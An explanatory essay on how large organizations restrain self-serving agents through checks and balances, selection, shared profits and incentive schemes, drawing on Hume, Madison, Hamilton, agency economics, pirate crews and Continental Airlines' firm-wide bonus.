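# Checks and Balances Versus Incentive Design in Large Organizations

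## Ambition and self-serving behaviour in organizations

Checks and balances and incentive design are two ways to keep people who hold power in a large organization working for those it exists to serve. Checks and balances divide power among several offices, each able to block, inspect or reverse what another does, and each with a motive to do so. Incentive design ties pay, promotion or tenure to performance, so that people benefit from doing useful work. Political writers developed much of the theory of divided power in the eighteenth century, while the economic theory of rewards inside organizations took its present shape from the 1970s on.

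Both methods respond to ambition, meaning the desire for advancement, power, wealth or reputation. An organization without ambitious people would struggle to fill its hardest posts. But ambition can also lead to self-serving behaviour, which benefits the person and harms the organization, and ranges from idling for an afternoon to seizing power.

### Why delegation creates the problem

In economics, the principal is the person or group for whom an organization does its work, such as a company's owners or a state's citizens. An agent acts and decides on the principal's behalf. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relation as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. The paper finds the problem of agents serving their principals imperfectly in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus,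 and at every level of a firm. For example, a chief executive who serves the owners imperfectly must rely on vice-presidents who serve the chief executive imperfectly. The paper opens with Adam Smith's 1776 complaint that company directors manage "other people's money" and will not watch over it as partners watch over their own.

A hypothetical purchasing officer buys the paper for a public body with 30,000 employees. She orders 100,000 boxes a year at about $30 each, and the public, which pays for them, is the principal. If she overpays by one dollar a box, the public loses $100,000 a year, while her salary stays the same.

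*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) explains that such a case is hard to fix only when the agent wants something different from the principal and also knows something the principal does not. If everyone shared the same aims, the only task left would be getting information to the right person. If the principal could see everything, a contract could specify each of the agent's acts, and differing aims would do no harm. The officer's superiors face both problems. They see the invoices, but not how many suppliers she telephoned, which economists call hidden action, or how low a price she knew a supplier would accept, which they call hidden knowledge. Sometimes both sides know the truth but cannot prove it to a court. For example, everyone in the building may know that the paper jams the printers, while the contract mentions only its weight and size.

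Better reporting narrows this gap but will not close it, because the agent's knowledge is usually why the principal hired her. A board that knew the paper trade as well as the officer does would need her much less. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that the principal "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

Control also costs money. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three items: what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the loss that remains after both have done what is worth doing. For the paper contract, these might be an auditor's fee, the work of keeping a public register of gifts from suppliers, and whatever overpayment still slips through. An organization that spends $150,000 a year on auditors to save $100,000 on paper is worse off.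 The sensible aim is therefore the lowest total cost, which normally leaves some self-serving behaviour in place.

Some agents need few checks or incentives because they are aligned, meaning they pursue the principal's goals without being made to. Misaligned agents don't pursue those goals unprompted, but they can look the same as aligned agents to the principal for years.

### Four harms

Slack work is the mildest harm from self-serving behaviour. For example, a procurement officer might renew last year's contract because calling other suppliers is tedious. She takes nothing and might be surprised to be called self-serving, but the public may pay more than it would have if she had compared prices.

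A purchasing officer steals deliberately when she accepts a supplier's offer of fifty cents for every box she buys at an inflated price. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people who enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Corruption, the category that includes bribes and kickbacks, appeared in 45% of all cases and in 83% of those from purchasing departments. Each examiner reported the largest case he or she had recently investigated, so the figures describe large, detected frauds and can't be used to estimate how many purchasing officers steal.

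Public bodies can lose more money on purchases through inefficiency than through theft. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for equivalent standardized goods. It separated active waste, which benefits the official who decides, as a bribe does, from passive waste, which does not. Passive waste made up 83% of the estimated total. Its causes include slack work, officials' lack of buying skill, and rules that prevent them from buying well. Stopping every bribe in the sample would therefore have left most of the waste in place.

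A third harm is building up one's own department. The officer asks for two assistants, then a warehouse, then a manager for the warehouse. Each December she spends whatever remains in the budget so that nobody cuts it the next year. She takes no money for herself and every order is genuine, but she gains rank. She may sincerely believe that the organization needs the warehouse.

Taking control of the organization is rarer than ordinary self-dealing and much worse. An employee who buys paper has little chance of doing it, but if she became head of procurement, she could steer contracts to firms owned by board members' relatives until no one on the board would vote to dismiss her. Chief executives also escape oversight when they choose the directors who supervise them, as do rulers when they suspend a constitution.

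Distinguishing these harms matters because a remedy for one may leave another untouched. Requiring a second signature on each invoice will stop many false invoices, but it will not make the officer call a fourth supplier. A bonus for low prices may well get her to call, but a bonus of five cents a box will not outbid a supplier who pays her fifty. Neither measure prevents her from ordering far too much paper at an excellent price with both signatures. An agent who has taken control can also rewrite the bonus and appoint the second signatory.

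In the ACFE survey of fraud cases, the median loss was $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee and $475,000 when it was an owner or executive. Schemes by owners and executives also ran longer before detection, a median of 23 months against 8. Employers dismissed 75% of the employees but only 52% of the owners and executives, and 12% of the owners and executives went unpunished, against 2% of the employees. Part of the difference arises because it is awkward to dismiss an owner, but power over their own judges and access to more money would produce the same pattern.

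### Four remedies

Selection means controlling conduct by choosing who is hired, kept and promoted. The public body could hire an officer whom former employers trust, let her buy for one small department for three years, and give her the large contract only if she has done that well. Selection is the only remedy that depends on finding an aligned agent instead of getting good conduct from a misaligned one, and when it succeeds it acts on all four harms. Its weakness is that character is hard to judge in advance. Among the culprits in the ACFE cases, 88% had no known fraud charge or conviction. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing amiss. A clean record therefore guarantees little, though these figures cannot show that checks are useless, because they leave out the people whom a check kept from being hired. Long service doesn't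 guarantee honesty either. The median loss was $200,000 where the culprit had served more than ten years, four times the figure for those in their first year, though long-serving staff also tend to hold posts with more to steal.

Under a shared outcome, members gain or lose with the whole organization, for example through equity or a partnership. The strongest version gives them the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after all fixed claims are met. A sole owner who buys her own paper needs no supervision because she bears the full loss from any waste. This incentive weakens as the share shrinks. Jensen and Meckling show that a manager who has sold part of a firm to outsiders will run it in a way that makes its total value lower than if the manager still owned all of it. If the public body's roughly 30,000 staff divided every saving equally, an officer who saved $100,000 on paper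 purchases would receive only $3.33.

An incentive scheme is a rule that ties an individual's pay, promotion or tenure to measured or judged performance. The body could pay the officer 5% of whatever she saves against last year's price, so the same $100,000 saving would earn her $5,000. That is enough to make her spend an afternoon looking for a cheaper supplier. The scheme puts her ambition to use, since she will look harder the more she wants money or advancement. Alexander Hamilton relied on the same mechanism in *The Federalist 72* when he argued that presidents should be free to seek re-election. The results depend on what the scheme measures. This one rewards a lower price, which is easy to record, but not the quality of the paper, the reliability of the supplier or the officer's honesty, which are harder to record.

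A check is a power held by one person or office to block, inspect or reverse what another does. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets rules for federal managers in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). These include a check called segregation of duties, which keeps any one individual from controlling all the critical stages of a process. For the paper contract, one employee states how much paper the offices need, the officer chooses the supplier, a storekeeper counts the boxes, and an accountant who answers to none of them pays the bill. Checks and balances also require that each of these people have a reason to use their power. A storekeeper who must answer for missing stock, for example, will count the boxes instead of just signing the delivery note. James Madison based his defence of the American constitution in *The Federalist 51* on this need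 for a motive. The arrangement requires several people and fails if they collude. GAO warns that segregation cannot wholly prevent fraud by employees acting together, and it tells managers with too few staff to design some other control.

Organizations mix these remedies in different proportions. *Incentives and the Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2019) contrasts incentives that encourage right behaviour with rules that curtail wrong behaviour, and notes that bureaucracies mostly use rules. A rule restrains only an agent whom someone else can catch and stop, so organizations that rely heavily on rules also need many checks.

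### Hume's maxim and Madison's order

The best-known answer to how much a designer should trust the people who will fill the posts comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay of the early 1740s, he adopts the maxim of earlier political writers that in fixing the checks of a constitution every man "ought to be supposed a knave", with no end but private interest. The alternative, on this view, is to depend on the good will of rulers, which amounts to having no security at all. Farrant and Paganelli call the passage the classic statement of worst-case thinking in political economy. The maxim supports restraint, but Hume also writes that we must govern the knave by his interest and, by means of it, make him "co-operate to public good", which is nearer to incentive design.

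Hume accepts the maxim as just in politics, but he finds it strange that it should be true there while it is "false in fact". Most people are not knaves, which raises the question of why institutions should be designed as if they were.

Hume's first answer is that honour is a great check on people acting alone but a much weaker one on people acting in a large group. Each member can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves their common interest, and he soon learns to ignore what opponents think of him. People will therefore go further for a party than they would for themselves. Hume's second answer is that a senate decides by majority, so if self-interest moves only the majority, the whole body acts as though none of its members cared about the public. In a chamber of 100, 51 self-interested members can determine the decisions, whatever the motives of the other 49.

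The argument from voting is the weaker of the two because it depends on self-interest moving a majority, which Hume asserts will always happen without supporting the claim. If only 20 of the 100 members were self-interested, majority rule would suppress their wishes instead of magnifying them. The argument from honour holds up better and applies well beyond parliaments, since colleagues in a purchasing department also approve of one another when they protect one of their own.

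Neither answer covers the officer who meets her supplier alone. For her the maxim needs another defence, which the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan later supplied. As The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* summarizes it, politicians should be treated as knaves because even a few acts of knavery can do very great damage. This defence depends on the size of the worst loss and on the principal's inability to tell in advance who will cause it, whatever most people are like. It is therefore strongest for posts from which someone could take control of the organization, and rather weak for buying paper, where the worst loss is limited and heavy precautions might cost more than they save.

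Hume used the maxim to test any divided government by asking whether the division of power makes each body's separate interest agree with the public interest. Where it does not, he expected faction, disorder and tyranny. He was puzzled that the British House of Commons of his day could have taken over the other powers of government but did not. He attributed this restraint to the private interests of its members, many of whom hoped for offices from the Crown.

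Madison published *The Federalist 57* in February 1788 to answer the charge that the proposed House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally credit Madison.) Madison writes that every constitution should first obtain rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take the most effective precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office.

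Madison lists five ties between representatives and the people. Voters will tend to choose people of some merit, and those chosen will feel grateful, at least for a time. Pride and vanity will attach representatives to a system that honours them, so their ambition helps sustain it. Frequent elections will remind them that they lose power unless they earn another term. Finally, any law they make also binds them and their friends, so they share its effects. Madison considers frequent elections essential, and says the other ties would be "very insufficient" without them. Although he puts finding good rulers first, he does not rely on their goodness, which in practice brings him close to Hume.

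Madison also thought that larger electorates could help select better representatives. Each representative would answer to five or six thousand voters, while members of the state legislatures answered to about five or six hundred. He argued that the larger group was more likely to contain a fit candidate and harder for the ambitious to manipulate or the rich to bribe. As evidence, he pointed out that large electorates already chose some state senators and governors, who had shown no special tendency to betray them. The argument depends on the principals choosing for themselves, and citizens do not elect a government's purchasing staff. In an organization of 30,000 employees, other agents make nearly every appointment, and they may have ambitions of their own.

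## Why small organizations can rely on selection and shared outcomes

The owners of a six-person workshop can choose every colleague themselves, while citizens cannot choose everyone who works for a 30,000-person public body. The workshop can also split its profits six ways, so that each person bears a sixth of any loss. Many small firms rely on little more than selection and shared profits, with no auditor, bonus scheme or second signature on invoices. The case for adding no further controls or incentives assumes that people with a large share in a result have little reason to spoil it, and that a small group can find members who would not want to. Both assumptions hold within limits that simple arithmetic can show.

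### What an equal share deters

Suppose n members own a firm in equal parts, so a member who harms the firm bears 1/n of the damage. One of them could steer a contract to her cousin, which would earn her $10,000 privately and cost the firm $200,000 in delays and lost customers. In a firm of five, her share of the loss would be $40,000, leaving her $30,000 worse off. In a firm of 100, her share would be only $2,000, leaving her $8,000 better off. Her gain equals her share of the loss at 20 members, so equal shares deter her only in a smaller firm.

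The limit of 20 is the firm's loss divided by the member's gain. The limit is high when an act costs the firm far more than the member gains, and very low for simple theft. A partner in a two-person firm who takes $10,000 from the till gains $10,000 and bears only $5,000 of the loss. Equal shares therefore give some protection against waste but almost none against theft, even in the smallest partnership. If partners seldom steal from each other, the reason must be something else, such as their honesty or how easily they would notice missing money.

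Similar arithmetic applies to slacking. Suppose the firm's output is the sum of the partners' efforts, and effort e places a burden on the partner equivalent to losing e²/2 units of output, so each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The marginal burden, meaning the added burden per unit of extra effort, is then e, and each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output. The partners do best as a group if each works until the marginal burden reaches 1, so the efficient effort is e = 1. But each partner, with a 1/n share, receives only 1/n of what she adds, so she stops when her marginal burden reaches 1/n and supplies only 1/n of the efficient effort.

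Two partners each work half as hard as would be best for them jointly, and ten partners each work a tenth as hard. Total output stays at 1, the amount a sole owner would produce, however many people join. Ten partners end up with a combined surplus (output minus the cost of effort) of 0.95, when they could have had 5.

Real partnerships rarely collapse this fast. People in a small firm can usually see each other's effort, care what their colleagues think and expect to work with them again, whereas the example assumes none of these things.

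### Holmström's theorem and the monitor

A better way of dividing the profits will not solve the problem, as the economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose total output is the only thing anyone can observe, a setting that Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, lay out formally. A sharing rule sets what each member receives at every level of output, and the payments always add up to exactly that output. Holmström showed that no such rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his or her own effort.

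A member will choose the efficient effort only if she receives all of every extra dollar she adds. With ten members, one more dollar of output would have to raise their combined pay by ten dollars, but they have only one dollar to share. Unequal shares do not solve this problem. If one member takes 91% and the other nine take 1% each, the first works almost as hard as she should and the rest hardly work at all.

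Holmström's solution is to withhold some of the output when the team misses its target. Suppose ten partners should produce $1 million together. If they do, each receives $100,000. If they fall short, each loses the full amount of the shortfall, so an output of $990,000 pays them $90,000 each. Every partner now bears the whole cost of her own slack. The remaining $90,000 has to go to an outsider, because the penalty would disappear if the partners could share the money afterwards. But the outsider then profits when the team falls short, and could pay one partner $20,000 to produce $10,000 less.

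The theorem also assumes that members care only about their average income. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that when members dislike risk, a rule that divides all output among them can sometimes produce efficient effort. His most powerful version is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one if output is low. People who dread a large loss will work hard to avoid it, but friends would probably not sign a contract that would ruin nine partners out of ten after a bad harvest.

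A more familiar remedy is to have somebody watch the workers. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, give the example of two men lifting cargo into a truck. The total weight they load in a day doesn't show how much each man contributed. The team can gain by having one person specialize in watching the others, adjusting their pay and replacing those who slack. The monitor must also be kept from slacking, so Alchian and Demsetz propose giving her the residual claim, which means she loses money if she stops paying attention.

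The ordinary owner-managed firm avoids the 1/n problem by giving one person the whole stake instead of spreading it among the members. This works for as many people as the owner can watch, perhaps a dozen on a loading dock. The owner of a firm with 30,000 employees must hire other monitors, who do not hold the residual claim and need watching themselves.

### Choosing trustworthy members

Selection also weakens as an organization grows, but in a different way. If each recruit has a 0.95 probability of being trustworthy, independently of the others, the chance that everyone in a group of n people is trustworthy is 0.95^n. That is about 60% for a group of ten and about 0.6% for a group of 100. The table shows these probabilities beside the results for the equal partnership.

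| Members | Effort, as a share of the efficient amount | Surplus, as a share of what was possible | Chance of no untrustworthy member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 0.6% |

The expected proportion of untrustworthy people is one in 20 at every size, but the larger group has almost no chance of having none, so it cannot do without safeguards. To have the same chance of this as a group of ten, a group of 100 would need each recruit to be trustworthy with probability 0.995. The 30,000-person organization would need a rate of only about one untrustworthy recruit in 59,000.

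Selection can fail in a small firm too, since a group of ten still has a 40% risk of including at least one untrustworthy person. But a small firm can correct the mistake more easily. Its members are likely to notice within months that a colleague's stories do not add up, and they can usually agree to part with that colleague without a formal procedure.

The assumption that recruits are independent is also doubtful. Founders should do better than 0.95 while they can still hire people they have worked with for years. But a dishonest manager who does the hiring can fill a department with friends, and this becomes more likely as the organization grows and the founders stop conducting interviews. Large organizations may also attract different applicants, which would change the 0.95 figure.

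### Repeated dealings and peer pressure

People who expect to go on working together have another reason to behave well. Suppose the partners in the equal partnership all begin by supplying the efficient effort of 1. If anyone does less, all of them permanently fall back to an effort of 1/n. A partner who cuts her effort gains in the first period, while the others are still working hard, but loses in every later period. The one-time gain equals the loss in each later period, whatever the size of the firm (with ten partners, both are 0.405). She will therefore keep supplying full effort as long as a dollar due next period is worth at least 50 cents to her today.

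In theory, then, repeated dealings restrain 1,000 partners as effectively as they restrain ten, but shirking is harder to notice among 1,000. If one of ten partners cuts her effort to a tenth, output drops by 9% and the others will ask why. If one of 1,000 partners cuts hers to a thousandth, output drops by 0.1%, which looks like normal variation. Even if the other 999 did notice, they would have to wreck their own firm to punish her.

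A boss who sees only a team's total output has more trouble detecting an idle worker as the team grows. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, treat the boss's task as something like a statistical test and find that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones. Suppose that luck moves each worker's monthly output up or down by about 20% of its normal level. In a team of four, the luck partly cancels out and typically moves the total by 40% of one person's output, so a completely idle member stands out. In a team of 100, it typically moves the total by twice one person's output, so an idle member is hard to detect. Rasmusen and Zenger found their prediction consistent with data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of US households.

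Colleagues can often see what a boss cannot, and they may act on it. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) start from the objection that free riding should eliminate the effect of profit sharing in any organization of significant size, then ask how shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring could preserve it. Guilt can affect people who shirk unobserved, but shame depends on people working where others can see them. Profit sharing gives colleagues a reason to care about shirking, since someone on a fixed wage loses nothing when a coworker goes home early.

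Dilution weakens peer pressure too. If one partner's idleness costs a firm of ten $50,000, each colleague loses $5,000 and has a good reason to confront the partner. In a firm of 1,000, each loses $50 and most would rather say nothing. Showing disapproval takes little effort, though, so peer pressure may still work in firms where the profit share alone would have no effect. It also requires people who can recognize slack work, as a lawyer can tell whether another lawyer's contract took a day or an hour. This may help explain why, as Kandel and Lazear observe, partnerships are common among people in similar occupations.

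Feelings about fairness may explain why most partnerships share profits equally. Economists often take equal sharing as given and then ask how partners cope with free riding. *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships* instead derives equal sharing as the optimal solution to this incentive problem when partners dislike inequality.

### When the people who decide are the owners

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen base a general hypothesis about ownership on small firms in which the same few people propose, approve, carry out and review the important decisions. Outsiders would be unwise to buy shares in such a firm, because nobody inside it could stop those few from enriching themselves at the outsiders' expense. The firm can solve this problem by allowing only these decision makers to hold residual claims. They then bear the losses from their own bad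 decisions, and the restriction "substitutes for costly control devices".

Sole proprietorships, partnerships and closely held companies follow this pattern. Any other shareholders are often relatives or business associates of the decision makers. Fama and Jensen think relatives make good minority owners because family members deal with one another in many ways over many years, which helps them watch and discipline one another. They also predict that outside investors in a small entrepreneurial firm will insist on separating the people who manage decisions from those who control them.

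Restricting ownership has two main drawbacks. It limits the choice of managers, since a firm that requires each partner to put in $200,000 must turn away a brilliant candidate who has no savings. It also concentrates risk. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $3 million or losing $1 million, for an average gain of $1 million. A firm with 10,000 shareholders would accept it, because the worst outcome costs each of them $100. For five partners the worst outcome is a loss of $200,000 each, which might be everything they have, so they may well refuse. Fama and Jensen therefore expect firms with restricted ownership to invest too little in risky projects and to compete less well as a result. These drawbacks are smaller in a small firm, which usually has less total risk to share and needs fewer specialized managers.

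Size is only a rough guide to where the arrangement works. Fama and Jensen put more weight on complexity, meaning how widely the detailed knowledge needed for decisions is spread among members who cannot easily pass it on. A research university may have few staff and modest assets, but it is complex because a dean cannot judge a chemist's experiment without the chemist. A mutual fund may hold billions of dollars while one or two people know everything relevant to its investments. The university has to spread decisions among many people, and it then needs ways to control those decisions.

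A small organization, however simple, can rely on shared outcomes only if the people who make its decisions can own it. In a ten-person charity, one director might know everything relevant, but nobody owns the surplus, so the charity cannot make its director bear the losses from a bad decision. Fama and Jensen therefore expect even small and simple nonprofits to have a board that approves and reviews what the managers propose. Mutual funds belong to their customers and need a similar separation between those who propose decisions and those who approve and review them.

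Large law and accounting firms fall in between. A small team of partners handles each case or audit and makes most of the decisions, because it knows the client. The partners share both the profits and the liability for one another's mistakes, so they have reason to watch and advise their colleagues. But it would be inefficient for many partners to all approve every important decision, so they elect a committee of managing partners to decide matters such as where to open an office or whom to dismiss. As these firms grow, they keep ownership restricted and add controls.

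Fama and Jensen base their argument mainly on which kinds of organizations survive. Competition does eliminate some badly governed firms, but taxes, liability rules and professional regulations could also explain why doctors and lawyers form partnerships. The argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why restricted ownership can work in a small firm than as proof that it is best for every firm that has it.

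### When promotion pays better than the project

Safi Bahcall, a biotechnology founder who writes about innovation, argues in the essay *Life at 32F* that as a group grows, ambitious people shift their time from the project to getting promoted. He compares a person's stake in the project with the perks of rank, such as a larger salary, a bonus and a parking space. When three people pursue an idea, each has a third of the outcome, and rank hardly matters. When 100 people pursue it, each has 1%. If every manager has five direct reports, the group also has a chief executive, five senior vice-presidents, 25 vice-presidents and 69 people below them who might want a promotion.

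A promotion might raise a $100,000 salary by 30%, or $30,000 a year. A one-third stake in an idea is worth as much if the idea earns $90,000 a year, but a 1% stake requires it to earn $3 million a year. Once the perks of promotion outweigh the stake, Bahcall argues, people do better by impressing their bosses than by rescuing a fragile project. One way to impress them is to point out flaws in other people's new ideas, which usually have many.

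In *Loonshots*, Bahcall puts the size above which employees gain more from politics than from project work at M = ES²F/G. Here E is the fraction of pay that depends on results, S is the number of people who report to each manager, and G is the rise in salary on promotion. F compares the return on skill at project work with the return on skill at politics. If E is 0.5, S is 6, F is 1 and G is 0.12, the threshold is 150 people. A firm can change each term. For example, smaller raises on promotion would increase the threshold.

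The model's central comparison leaves out how much a person's actions affect either reward. An employee with a 1% stake who can save a $10 million idea stands to gain $100,000, more than the raise would pay in three years. An employee whose support makes no difference to the idea gains nothing by helping it, however large her stake. The model also treats politics and useful work as competing activities, though Bahcall concedes that they sometimes overlap. Where bosses can recognize good work, seeking promotion means doing more of it.

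Bahcall compares the shift toward politics to water freezing at 32°F and considers it inevitable as groups grow. But each person's stake of 1/n shrinks smoothly as the group grows, and people differ in how much they want a title, so politics should normally spread gradually. A sudden change would require people's choices to reinforce one another, as they might if honest project work became pointless once most colleagues turned to politics. The essay draws on Bahcall's experience of the drug industry and offers no measurements of firms above and below the threshold. Politics plausibly grows with size, but a figure such as 150 is only a rough guess.

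### A large firm with a shared bonus

In February 1995, Continental Airlines promised a monthly bonus to all 35,000 of its hourly employees if the company as a whole met a performance goal. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found evidence that the scheme raised performance. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 1/n calculation, which would lead economists to expect free riding to defeat the scheme.

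*Do Firms Game Quality Ratings* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2010) reports that the airline paid each full-time employee $65 in any month when it ranked among the top five for punctuality in the US Department of Transportation's tables. An employee who secured that ranking single-handedly would have earned the workforce about $2.3 million and kept $65. More realistically, if her extra effort raised the airline's chances by one in a thousand, her expected gain was 6.5 cents.

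Knez and Simester attribute the bonus's success to Continental's autonomous work groups, whose members could watch and press one another. If they are right, Continental succeeded by recreating the conditions of many small firms. But this doesn't fully explain why employees would press their colleagues, since an employee who speaks up also receives only $65, and only if the whole airline does well. The bonus may have mattered more because it gave the groups a shared aim and a monthly result to talk about, while the pressure came from daily contact.

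Other changes might also account for some of the improvement. Forbes and colleagues note that in the same campaign Continental allowed more time between flights and replaced or rotated the senior manager at every airport. To address this, the working-paper version, *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2000), compares airports where workers could earn the bonus with airports where they could not. The comparison would remove the effect of anything that helped both kinds of airport equally, but not the effect of a new manager who had more influence over Continental's own staff than over a contractor's.

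Part of the better ranking also came from attention to the cut-off for late flights. The department counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. While the bonus was in place, Continental flights heading for a delay of 15 to 16 minutes took 13% less time to taxi to the gate than those heading for a delay of under ten minutes. At airlines without a bonus, the difference was almost 8%. Forbes and colleagues estimate that this behaviour lifted Continental by at least one place in more than half of the months after the scheme began. A shared reward can therefore affect behaviour in a very large firm, but some of the behaviour at Continental did little for passengers.

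### Small groups that needed checks

Small groups can also fail in ways that the arithmetic does not predict. In *An Org Games Example*, the economist Robin Hanson recalls a research project with about a dozen members, most with doctorates. A software developer, whom Hanson calls Sam, owned the code he wrote. Nobody minded, because he was only implementing methods that others had designed, and someone else could have written the same programs. When colleagues suggested obvious ways to speed up the system, Sam said it was too early.

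During a quiet period, Sam replaced part of the system with a faster method of his own, without asking or fully explaining it. After that, the others could not take on a new grant or client without paying him what he demanded. He never showed that his method was faster than the obvious improvements would have been, and nobody asked him to. The manager went along with Sam because it was the easiest way to avoid a confrontation, and Hanson is sure that Sam had paid no bribe.

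This is one participant's memory of a dispute, and Sam might tell it differently. It fits Fama and Jensen's distinction, since the project was small but became complex once only Sam understood a vital part of it. His private claim on the code was also worth more to him than his share in the project's success. Peer pressure did not help, because in a close group the wish to stay on good terms can protect a person who oversteps as easily as restrain them.

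Pirate crews of the early eighteenth century tried to prevent this sort of capture even though they shared their gains so fully, which makes them a hard case for relying on shared outcomes. Leeson (2007), in *An-arrgh-chy*, points out that pirates stole their ships and so had no absent owners. The crew owned the ship jointly and were both principals and agents. Captains received nearly the same pay, food and lodging as everyone else. Records of 37 pirate ships from 1716 to 1726 suggest an average crew of about 80, which is small for an organization but large for a ship. Selection can have given them little protection. Even if each pirate had been trustworthy with probability 0.95, which seems generous, the chance that all 80 were trustworthy would have been less than 2%.

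Pirate crews divided their captain's power because electing him and sharing the outcome with him were not enough. The captain had absolute command when chasing or fighting another ship, because battle left no time for debate. At other times, an elected quartermaster controlled the provisions, divided the loot, settled quarrels and punished minor offences. The crew could depose either man by vote, and Charles Vane's crew removed him as captain for cowardice. Written articles set rules for the quartermaster, so that he could not abuse the powers taken from the captain. Several captains once borrowed fine clothes from the loot to impress women ashore. Their crews were furious, because the captains had not asked the quartermaster and might next take whatever they liked.

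Crews still needed these precautions under joint ownership, for the reason shown in the earlier example of the till. Sharing the prize gave the captain and crew a common interest in making it large, but it did much less to stop the captain from taking a larger part of it. A captain in a crew of 80 who took $100 worth of the common goods would have borne $1.25 of the loss himself.

Sailors on merchant ships had no such protection. A typical 200-ton merchant ship carried only 13 to 17 men and belonged to a dozen or so merchants who stayed on land. To keep captains loyal, the owners gave them small shares in the ship and, where possible, appointed relatives of one of the owners. Selection and shared outcomes worked fairly well for the owners, but the sailors had no share and no vote, and some captains cut their rations, cheated them of wages or beat them savagely. Historians have documented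 fewer than 60 mutinies on English and American merchant ships from 1700 to 1750, about half of which succeeded. A mutiny needed nearly everyone's support, and those who joined a failed one faced the captain's revenge.

Leeson relies on memoirs of captives, trial testimony and a history of piracy published in the 1720s. Men on trial for piracy had good reason to blame the cruelty of their former captains, and Leeson warns against exaggerating how common such cruelty was, but the broad contrast is still informative. The pirates could divide power because they had no distant owners who needed one loyal officer in full control. The check also took little effort, since a captain could hardly hide an extra ration from people who walked in and out of his cabin.

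### Self-government and entrenched managers

Pirates could not ask a court to enforce their agreements. Most organizations are in a similar position day to day, since no judge will intervene when a colleague slacks off. In *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, Ferreira and Li (2024) model groups that cannot rely on courts. The June 2026 version reaches a much less democratic result than the pirates did.

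In their model, two members produce something together and split it equally. Each can shirk, work or overwork. The product of one member's work is worth more to the pair than the effort it takes, but that member makes all the effort and receives only half the product. If both care enough about the future, the threat of leaving keeps them working and they need no manager. If they are too impatient, the organization can give one of them a "whip", the power to see what the other has done and to punish shirking before the period ends, for example by assigning unpleasant tasks.

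Giving both members a whip achieves nothing, because whoever punished first would be punished in return, so neither would start. Taking turns with one whip also fails. Nobody can whip the manager, who holds it, so only the prospect of a good future in the organization will make her work, and the organization cannot promise such a future to everyone who takes a turn. The most efficient arrangement is a permanent manager who receives more than her subordinate. Ferreira and Li conclude that an organization cannot usually be self-governing, decentralized and efficient at once.

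Suppose that working costs a member $6 and produces $10, while overworking costs $12 and produces $14. If both members work, each earns $4 a period. A member who shirks while the other works gets $5, but the partnership then breaks up. Members who value a dollar due next period at 20 cents or more will therefore keep working without a manager. If they value it at only 16 cents, cooperation without a manager fails and both get nothing. In the best arrangement with a manager that stays the same from period to period, the manager always works and averages $5.25, while the subordinate overworks about five-eighths of the time and averages $1.50. The subordinate still prefers this to getting nothing. Ferreira and Li find that making the manager's hold on power more secure benefits only the subordinate, because a manager with more to lose has more reason to work when the subordinate can threaten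 to leave.

The members in this example are extremely impatient. Under the assumptions that Ferreira and Li use for most of their analysis, permanent managers are necessary only if members value next period's dollar at less than 33 cents. Members might be that impatient if they expect to leave soon or if each period lasts for years. Founders who plan to work together for a decade and settle their accounts every month are more patient, so the model predicts that the threat of leaving is enough without permanent managers.

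Pirates may well have been impatient, since their careers tended to end badly, yet they kept elections, two senior officers and nearly equal pay. In the model, a subordinate's only effective recourse is to leave, and two people with power over each other are deadlocked. But a pirate crew could settle a quarrel between the captain and the quartermaster by vote, and the captain could not retaliate against 80 men. When Christopher Moody's crew lost patience with him, they forced him and twelve of his supporters into an open boat, and nobody heard from them again.

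## Incentive schemes: how rewards can direct ambition

The permanent manager in Ferreira and Li's model works because she has a good position to lose. Alexander Hamilton made much the same argument about presidents in March 1788, when some Americans wanted the new constitution to bar a president from office after one term, either for some years or for life. In *Federalist, no. 72*, he wrote that the best security for people's fidelity is to "make their interest coincide with their duty", and he thought a bar on re-election would separate the two.

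Hamilton argued that a dutiful president who had to leave office on a set date would slacken, because few people work as hard when they will lose a post however well they do. Even a president who loved fame would not start a long and difficult project if a less able successor might have to finish it. Voters could expect at most "the negative merit of not doing harm". A greedy president would steal as much as possible before the term ended. With some hope of staying, the same person might settle for the ordinary income of the office rather than risk it, so that "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice". An ambitious president who was certain to lose the highest post in the country would be much more tempted to seize power than one who could keep the post by governing well.

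Hamilton doubted supporters' claims that a bar on re-election would make presidents more independent and the people safer. He argued that a departing president still has friends to favour, and may avoid making enemies whom he will soon meet as a private citizen. A popular leader might also persuade voters that the bar insulted them, and use their anger to stay in power illegally.

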